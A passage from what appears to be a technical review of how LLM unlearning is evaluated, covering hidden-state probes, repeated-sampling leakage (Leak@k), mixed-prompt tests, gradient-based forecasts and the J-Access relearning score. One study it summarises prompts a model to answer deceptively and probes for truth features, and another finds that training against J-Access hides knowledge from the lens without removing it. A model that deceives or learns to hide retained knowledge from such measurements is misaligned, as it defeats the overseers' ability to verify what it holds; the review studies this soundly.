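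Goel and colleagues compared this rule with one that declines to answer when entropy is high, which is close to using energy. For the Llama model unlearned with RMU, forget quality rose from 0.72 to 0.77 with the entropy rule and to 0.83 with the risk score. They conclude that models can stay confident about data they failed to forget. However, the comparison favours the probes, because they were trained on labelled forget samples and the entropy rule was not. The risk score also requires the provider to keep running the original model, which still contains the data someone asked to have deleted.

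### Directions that the output ignores

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, try to prove that a fact can remain in a model's final hidden state $h$ without showing in its output. Suppose moving $h$ one unit in some direction $v$ adds almost the same amount, $\lambda$, to every logit. Softmax cancels the common amount, so the probabilities barely change. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest absolute difference between $\lambda$ and any token's logit change.

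Let $S$ be the fact, $C$ the text so far and $Z$ the next token. For each value of $S$, let $\mu_S$ be the average position of $h$ along $v$, and let $\tau^2$ be the variance of the remaining noise in that direction. The theorem gives two bounds on mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another:

$$I(S;h) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\log\left(1+\frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\right), \qquad I(S;Z\,|\,C) \le \varepsilon^2\,\text{Var}(\mu_S).$$

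$N(\mu_S)$ is the entropy power, which equals the variance when $\mu_S$ is normally distributed. If that variance is 9, $\tau^2 = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the hidden state contains at least 1.15 nats of information about the fact, while the next token contains at most 0.0009.

Moving along $v$ adds nearly the same amount to every logit, so it can change the energy without changing any reply. If $\lambda$ is close to zero, the energy barely changes either.

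The theorem is weak here because it relies on an assumption the model doesn't meet. It assumes that the noise is normally distributed and independent of both the text so far and the fact. But the model computes $h$ from that text, so the text determines $h$ completely and there is no independent noise.

This also makes the second bound uninformative. Once the text is fixed, so are the probabilities for the next token, and the token drawn from them carries no more information about the fact. $I(S;Z|C)$ is therefore zero for every model, including an original model that answers perfectly. The first bound doesn't hold the text fixed, so it also counts any information about the fact in the question itself. The point about directions that softmax ignores still holds, but only experiments can show whether unlearning hides facts there.

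For those experiments, Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a new output layer on the hidden states at each layer of the unlearned model. They started from the model's own output weights, trained on 80% of the forget samples for up to 50 passes, and tested whether the new output layer could generate answers to the other 20%. The tests covered three datasets:

- On TOFU, they used a 1-billion-parameter Llama model unlearned with NPO, SimNPO or RMU.
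- On MUSE's News texts, they used Llama-2-7B with GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO and two methods designed to make unlearning more robust, SURE and SAM.
- On the WMDP biology questions, they used Zephyr-7B with GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO and RMU, and asked for free-form answers instead of multiple choice.

Most of the unlearned models revealed more through the new output layers than through their own answers. One News question is about the year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish, which was 2005. Models unlearned with NPO, SAM and SimNPO answered 2004, 2001 and 2000, but the output layer trained on layer 28 gave 2005 for all three. On WMDP, RMU had the lowest multiple-choice accuracy of the methods compared (31.2%), but it leaked substantially more than SimNPO and NPO when the new output layers generated free-form answers.

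The study's main weakness is that it doesn't apply the same procedure to a retrained model. A model that had never seen the BBC article might still produce the right year for the stag party question, because John and Furnish entered a civil partnership in December 2005.

The new output layer may also learn the facts itself. It has roughly 260 million weights in the 1-billion-parameter Llama, and questions about the same TOFU author could appear in both the training and test samples. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) argues that tests should add as little new information to an unlearned model as possible, but this test trains the new layer on most of the forget set.

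Reisizadeh and colleagues also propose a method called PARS, which trains a model to make such probes fail. On TOFU, the share of answers that conveyed the true fact fell to 13.0%, compared with 18.6% for NPO and 26.7% for the original model. But after relearning, the share rose to 20.4% for both PARS and NPO. Reisizadeh and colleagues claim perfect forgetting on TOFU in their introduction, but their results table doesn't support this.

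### Information that the model may never use

Even a well-controlled probe shows only that information is available, and the model may not use it to answer. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked three vision-language models whether a particular object was in a picture. Probes on the hidden states could identify nearly every property of the scene, including the colours of background objects irrelevant to the question.

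The logits also contained information beyond the answer. The two highest mainly indicated whether the picture was blurred or noisy, but larger sets also indicated the object's size and material. A probe that reads many logits might therefore find traces of a forgotten fact that the energy score loses by combining the logits into one number.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, directly tested whether a model uses the information a probe detects. They told Gemma-2-9B to answer true-or-false questions deceptively and split its hidden states into 16,384 features. They compared the features that mattered most to a truth probe with those that most affected the model's answer. Only about 12% of the top features were the same.

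Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's answer changed 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many features the researchers removed. Removing features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. The gap was smaller on new data, at 12% for the shared features and 8.5% for the probe-only features. Much of what the probe used therefore had only a small influence on the answer. The experiment didn't involve unlearning, so the proportions could be different for unlearned facts.

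Ordinary models also contain information they don't use, so finding a fact in the hidden layers doesn't by itself show that unlearning failed. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined cases where a model had chosen the wrong answer from about 50 candidates. A probe on the final layer still identified the right answer 74% of the time.

Patching is stronger evidence than probing because a language model's layers turn the hidden states into an answer. But in UDS those layers belong to the original model, which still holds the fact. A low score shows that the original model can use the unlearned model's hidden states, but the unlearned model's later layers may no longer be able to use them.

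Even so, someone with the weights could train a probe, edit the later layers or fine-tune the model until it uses the fact again.

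## Do the scores predict what the model will say later?

A provider who checks a model's logits or hidden layers usually wants to know how the model will behave after release. Users may ask the same question many times, mix it with other questions, or train the model further if they have the weights. Researchers have tested unlearned models under each of these conditions, though mostly with scores other than energy.

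### Asking the same question many times

Most unlearning tests use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most likely next token and so gives only one answer to each question. Deployed chatbots usually sample tokens according to their probabilities, so a user who asks again may get a different answer.

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measure what a persistent user could find. The model answers a question $k$ times, and only the most revealing answer counts:

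$$\text{Leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{1\le j\le k} S_j\right].$$

$S_j$ is a number from 0 to 1 for how much answer $j$ reveals. On TOFU, it is 1 if a separate model judges that the answer implies the true one, and 0 otherwise. To get a steadier estimate, the researchers sample $n = 200$ answers and calculate how often a random batch of $k$ would contain a leak. If $c$ of the $n$ answers leak, the estimate is

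$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

Two leaks in 200 answers give a Leak@64 of 0.54. Someone who asks 64 times therefore has about an even chance of seeing a fact that appears in 1% of answers.

A single pass through the model can easily miss a leak this rare. Suppose that after "writes in the genre of", an unlearned model gives "Romance" a probability of 0.98 and "Historical" 0.02. Greedy decoding always produces "Romance", but 128 sampled answers have a 92% chance of including "Historical" at least once. Removing "Historical" from the options would raise the energy at that position by only 0.02. The probability of the recorded answer does reflect the 0.02, but it misses leaks worded differently.

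The first revealing word also makes the rest of the answer more likely. In one of Reisizadeh and colleagues' examples, the model rarely began the forgotten answer, but once it had sampled the first token, it gave high probability to the tokens that followed.

One TOFU question asks for the name of an author born in Tel Aviv on 25 May 1930. The correct answer is Moshe Ben-David. When sampled with little randomness, a model unlearned with NPO answered "Amos Golan", the same wrong name the retrained model gave. With more randomness, at least one of its 128 answers named Ben-David, while the retrained model's most revealing answer was still Golan. This is good evidence that the NPO model had kept the name.

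Another example is less convincing. A MUSE question asks which number will replace bus route 666 to Hel in Poland, and the answer is 669. Models unlearned with GradDiff and NPO both produced 669 within 64 samples, but so did the retrained model, which had never seen the article.

The table shows the average results for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that had to forget 20 TOFU authors. BLUR-NPO is a variant of NPO, LoUK is another unlearning method, and RULE is Reisizadeh and colleagues' own method.

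| Model | Leak@1 | Leak@16 | Leak@128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.29 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| GradDiff | 0.26 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| NPO | 0.21 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Retrained | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| LoUK | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| RULE with GradDiff | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

The retrained model's rise from 0.17 to 0.62 can't come from memory of the forgotten authors. Some of the rise comes from lucky guessing, and some may come from mistakes by the judging model, which accumulate as $k$ grows. If the judge wrongly accepted 1% of answers, it would find a false leak in 72% of batches of 128.

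Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that almost all existing methods fail to make models forget. GradDiff and NPO do leak more than the retrained model, but BLUR-NPO and LoUK leak less at every value of $k$. Low averages can still hide individual leaks. In one set of samples, the BLUR-NPO model revealed that Ji-Yeon Park's books focus on leadership, while the retrained model's most revealing answer was psychology.

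The averages also show that leakage varies widely between questions. If every question were equally likely to leak, NPO's Leak@1 of 0.21 would grow to about 0.98 at $k = 16$. It is actually 0.56, so some questions leak often and others almost never.

RULE repeatedly samples answers from the model and adds those that reveal the fact to the forget set. The final model gives the true answer far less often than one that never learned it. It may refuse, repeat one wrong answer or avoid the true one, but in each case it behaves differently from a retrained model. *Compared to What?* found the same kind of avoidance in log-probabilities.

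Leakage also depends on the sampling settings. Many systems use top-p sampling, which limits the choice to the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to $p$. At $p = 0.2$, this often leaves only one token, and leakage on TOFU barely grew with $k$ even at a high temperature. Raising $p$ to 1.0 caused clear leakage even at a low temperature. A provider who tests a model with a low $p$ and deploys it with a high one could therefore miss most of the leaks.

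On the WMDP biology questions, the RMU model leaked more as the number of samples grew, while the NPO model stayed at 26% accuracy whatever the settings. The NPO model's lack of leakage came from over-unlearning. When the researchers added "I don't know" as a fifth option, it chose that option more than 90% of the time, and when they asked for free-form answers, it produced gibberish.

### Where the probability goes

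When training lowers the probability of one answer, other answers must become more likely. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, argue that much of the lost probability moves to answers the model already favoured, which often state the same fact in other words. They call this the squeezing effect and call the model's high-confidence answers its beliefs.

For example, the TOFU author Hsiao Yun-Hwa writes her books "in English to reach a global audience". After NPO, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model replied, "She mainly writes in English." The probability of the recorded answer had dropped from 0.98 to 0.06 and the ROUGE score from 1.00 to 0.20, which looks like successful forgetting. But a model that had never heard of her could reasonably guess English, so this example doesn't prove that the fact survived.

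Li and colleagues' broader experiment is stronger evidence. They collected many different answers from the original model and grouped them by high, middle or low probability. A language model judge rated the high-probability answers closest in meaning to the true ones. Answers from the NPO model were nearly as close, and considerably closer than the retrained model's.

The researchers also tracked the groups' probabilities during training. Both gradient ascent and NPO initially made the high-probability answers more likely. Gradient ascent later damaged the model so much that these answers became unlikely too, but under NPO they stayed likely. The alternatives with the highest probability under the original model therefore help predict what an NPO model will output.

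Li and colleagues use these alternatives in training. Their token-level method spreads the pressure at each position $i$ over several tokens:

$$t_i = \lambda q_i + (1-\lambda)e_i.$$

Here $e_i$ puts all the weight on the recorded token, $q_i$ spreads it over the tokens that are currently most likely under the model, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Training lowers the log-probability of each token in proportion to its weight in $t_i$. The sequence-level method instead samples whole high-confidence answers and adds them to the forget set, whether or not they are true. RULE, by contrast, adds only answers that reveal the fact.

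The gains depend on the task. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama that had to forget 20 authors, the sequence-level method scored 0.64 on a combined measure of forgetting and usefulness, NPO scored 0.63, and the retrained model scored 0.65. With two authors to forget, the sequence-level method scored 0.49 and NPO scored 0.44, but the retrained model scored 0.62.

Penalising everything the model favours also penalises the sensible guesses that a retrained model would make. The token-level method spreads probability more evenly, so it should tend to raise the energy too. But the higher energy wouldn't show whether training had suppressed a memory or an ordinary guess.

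### Forgotten and retained questions in one prompt

AUROC compares forget and retain samples that the model reads separately. Jeung, Yoon and No (2025), in *SEPS*, test whether the model can still tell them apart when a forget question and a retain question appear in the same prompt. They try both orders and score each answer by averaging its word overlap, its similarity in meaning and a language model's rating. If $R$ is the average score on the retain questions and $F$ is the average on the forget questions, then

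$$\text{SEPS} = \max(R-F,\,0).$$

A score of 1 means the model answers every retain question correctly and reveals nothing about the forget questions. A model that answers everything or refuses everything gets about 0.

Most methods had a SEPS close to 0 on TOFU with Llama-2-7B, even when they did well on separate questions. The clearest case is a method that trains the model towards a uniform distribution over the vocabulary on forget answers and continues ordinary training on retain answers. With two authors to forget, it scored 0.97 for forgetting and 0.72 for usefulness on separate questions, but its SEPS was 0.04.

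This result matters for energy because a high energy score is also supposed to indicate a uniform distribution. The model would probably have high energies on forget answers and a high AUROC on questions asked separately, although Jeung and colleagues didn't compute either. But when the prompt also contained a forget question, the model answered retain questions about as badly as forget questions. Testers could look for this problem by also computing energies on prompts that mix the two kinds of question.

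Models taught to say "I don't know" fail differently, tending to answer the first question and refuse the second, whichever one they should have forgotten. This looks like perfect behaviour when the retain question comes first, but when the forget question comes first, the model gives the fact it should have forgotten and withholds the one it should have kept.

These models also answered a forget question better when a second one followed it than when it was asked alone. The second question doesn't supply the answer to the first, so the models must have kept some of the information they left out when asked it alone.

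Jeung and colleagues reduced both problems by training on mixed prompts. The version that trains the model to refuse reached a SEPS of 0.55, and the version that trains it towards a uniform distribution reached 0.18, compared with 0.28 for the best existing method. The refusal version worked in both orders, but the uniform version still did poorly when the forget question came first. In another test, with up to eight questions per prompt, both versions separated forget and retain questions better than the existing methods. That test had only 180 prompts, and none involved long conversations or deliberate attacks.

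### Predicting which samples will go wrong

A provider can't tell from an average over many questions which record needs more attention. *Loss is Not Behavior* (Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail, 2026) tested whether scores computed before unlearning could predict which samples would end up furthest from the retrained model.

Their scores use gradients instead of energy. For each sample $j$, let $g_j$ be the gradient of the loss on its answer, which shows how a change in each weight would affect that loss. Let $H$ be an estimate of the loss's curvature, which shows how firmly the training data hold the weights in place. The score for a forget sample is

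$$g_j^\top H^{-1}g_j.$$

It is high when the sample pulls the weights in directions that the rest of the data barely constrain. The score for a retain sample $i$ is

$$\sum_{j}|g_i^\top H^{-1}g_j|,$$

summed over the forget samples. It is high when the gradients overlap, which means that unlearning is likely to disturb the retain sample as well.

Zhao and colleagues computed the scores once on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained on TOFU, then made the model unlearn either two or ten authors, using three random seeds. For each sample, they measured the absolute difference between the unlearned and retrained models' losses on the recorded answer. The table shows the rank correlation between the scores and these differences, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

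| Method | Authors forgotten | Retain samples | Forget samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 2 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| GradDiff | 10 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| NPO | 2 | 0.49 | 0.00 |
| NPO | 10 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| SimNPO | 10 | 0.32 | 0.23 |

All the correlations except NPO's 0.00 are larger than chance would explain, but they are weak. Suppose a provider uses the scores to choose 50 of 200 forget samples for closer inspection. If the scores and differences follow a joint normal distribution with a rank correlation of 0.29, the 50 chosen would include about 19 of the 50 samples furthest from the retrained model, compared with 12 or 13 for a random choice. With a correlation of 0.14, they would include about 16. With 400 retain samples and a correlation of 0.49, choosing 100 would find about 48 of the 100 furthest from the retrained model.

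That is enough to help a provider decide which samples to check first, but not to rule out a problem with any particular sample. Two simpler scores, the original model's ordinary loss and the size of its gradient, do about as well. Depending on the method and samples, the correlation for Zhao and colleagues' score was between 0.17 lower and 0.06 higher than for these simpler scores. The scores also don't predict the size of the difference from the retrained model, so they can't show whether that difference is acceptably small for a low-ranked sample.

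Even a perfect prediction of these differences wouldn't fully predict the model's replies, because the loss covers only the recorded answer. Zhao and colleagues show the problem with a small handwritten-digit classifier made to forget one digit. Four unlearning methods produced models with almost the same loss on that digit, between 4.37 and 4.40, and none of the models classified it correctly. Yet the typical distance between their logits and the retrained model's ranged from 0.009 to 0.509. Two models with the same summary score can therefore behave quite differently, and energy is also a summary score.

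### Forecasting whether facts return

Relearning is the hardest of these conditions to predict, because it changes the model after the test. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score called J-Access to estimate how easily forgotten knowledge will return. It measures how often a forgotten concept is still close to the model's output even though the model doesn't express it.

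The test uses questions that point to a forgotten author without giving the name, as the question about the author born in Tel Aviv does. The forgotten concept is then any part of the author's name. To look for it, the researchers use the Jacobian lens, which translates a hidden state $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ into a score for every token:

$$z_\ell = W\,\text{Norm}(J_\ell h_\ell).$$

$J_\ell$ estimates how the later layers transform the hidden state, on average over ordinary text. Norm is the model's normalisation step, and $W$ is the matrix that produces its logits. The logit lens leaves out $J_\ell$, so it can fail if unlearning has changed how the layers represent information.

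A question counts as accessible if part of the name is among the ten highest-scoring tokens at any of the chosen layers and positions. Song and colleagues include only questions for which the model's own answer doesn't contain any part of the name. Let $A$ be the share of these questions that are accessible. Then

$$\text{J-Access} = \frac{A_{\text{unlearned}}-A_{\text{retrained}}}{A_{\text{original}}-A_{\text{retrained}}}.$$

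If the shares are 45% for the unlearned model, 10% for the retrained model and 60% for the original, J-Access is 0.70. A score of 0 means the name is no more accessible than in the retrained model, and 1 means it is as accessible as in the original.

Song and colleagues applied the test to 398 public models that had unlearned 20 TOFU authors with eight methods. In 85% of them, the forgotten names were more accessible than in the retrained model, and the median J-Access was 0.69. The score also agreed fairly well with the Unlearning Depth Score (rank correlation -0.72). The correlation is negative because a high depth score means more complete erasure.

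NPO had a median J-Access of 0.00, which seems to conflict with the leaks that Reisizadeh and colleagues found. One possible reason is that J-Access leaves out questions that the model answers with the author's name. The models were also trained with different settings. A low J-Access therefore doesn't replace testing the model's answers.

To test the forecasts, the researchers briefly trained selected models on questions about some of the forgotten authors, then asked them about other forgotten authors. A fact counted as revived if its ROUGE score rose from below half of the original model's score to at least half. The retrained model received the same training, so subtracting its revival rate removes the share of revivals due to new learning or better guesses.

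| What J-Access predicts | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Excess revival, all models | 0.35 |
| Excess revival, adjusted for earlier forgetting and usefulness scores | 0.33 |
| Excess revival, among models using the same method | 0.45 |
| The same, counting words from the answers as well as names | 0.71 |
| Excess revival, among models that passed the forgetting test | 0.18 |
| Number of training steps before recovery | -0.70 |

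The correlation of 0.71 is the most useful result here, because it comes from comparing models unlearned with the same method. But a provider would most want a forecast for models that already seem to have forgotten the fact, and for those models the correlation is only 0.18.

The correlation with recovery time also calls for caution, because a model counts as recovered when its average probability for the true answers reaches half of the original model's level, so a model that starts closer to that level has less to regain. Song and colleagues don't report a version of the -0.70 correlation that adjusts for this starting point. They also don't show whether average answer probability, which takes less compute, could predict recovery across models equally well.

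They do compare J-Access with simpler scores for telling the individual facts that return from those that don't.

| Score before relearning | AUROC for individual facts |
|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.582 |
| Best of six membership inference scores | 0.579 |
| J-Access with answer words | 0.555 |
| Logit lens | 0.548 |
| J-Access, version fixed in advance | 0.504 |

None of the scores predicts much better than guessing, though the two based on the model's output do slightly better than J-Access. Adding J-Access to a predictor that already used the output scores raised its AUROC by only 0.0002.

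Song and colleagues suggest that unlearning may disable a route that many facts share instead of erasing each one. Training on a few facts could reopen this route, and the new training might then mostly determine which other facts return. This explanation fits the difference between the two sets of results, but the experiment doesn't test it directly. J-Access may help a provider choose between models, but a person can't use it to learn whether their own record is likely to return.

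### When the score becomes the goal

If accessible knowledge makes recovery more likely, training a model to lower J-Access might help prevent recovery. Song and colleagues tried this by adding a penalty for accessible concepts to the unlearning loss, with three random seeds at each penalty strength.

| Penalty strength | J-Access | Unlearning Depth Score | Usefulness | Revival rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
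| 0 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.283 |
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.347 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.387 |

The penalty lowered J-Access, but more facts returned after relearning, so a model can improve on this score while its unlearned facts become easier to restore. The training seems to have made the knowledge harder to detect with the lens without removing it, because the depth score hardly changed. The fall in J-Access was modest and the model also became less useful, so the experiment doesn't rule out a better penalty.

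Low J-Access was a better sign that a fact would stay forgotten when nobody had trained the model to produce it. GradDiff models with a high depth score had a J-Access of 0.09 and a revival rate of 0.025, while those with a low depth score had 0.62 and 0.800. RMU models showed the same pattern, with revival rates of 0.000 for high depth scores and 0.695 for low ones.

The same concern applies to models that Yang and colleagues trained on the energy score. Such a model may have high energies on forget samples because the knowledge is gone or because training raised the score in some other way. Judging it requires a measure that wasn't part of the training, such as sampled answers or the rate at which facts return.

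None of these studies tested whether high energy before relearning means that fewer facts will return. Of the scores that Song and colleagues tested on individual facts, answer probability is the closest to energy, but its AUROC of 0.582 doesn't apply to energy, which is computed without the true answer. The 398 models are public, so researchers could compute the models' energy scores before relearning and compare the resulting forecasts with those from J-Access and answer probability, for whole models and for individual facts.
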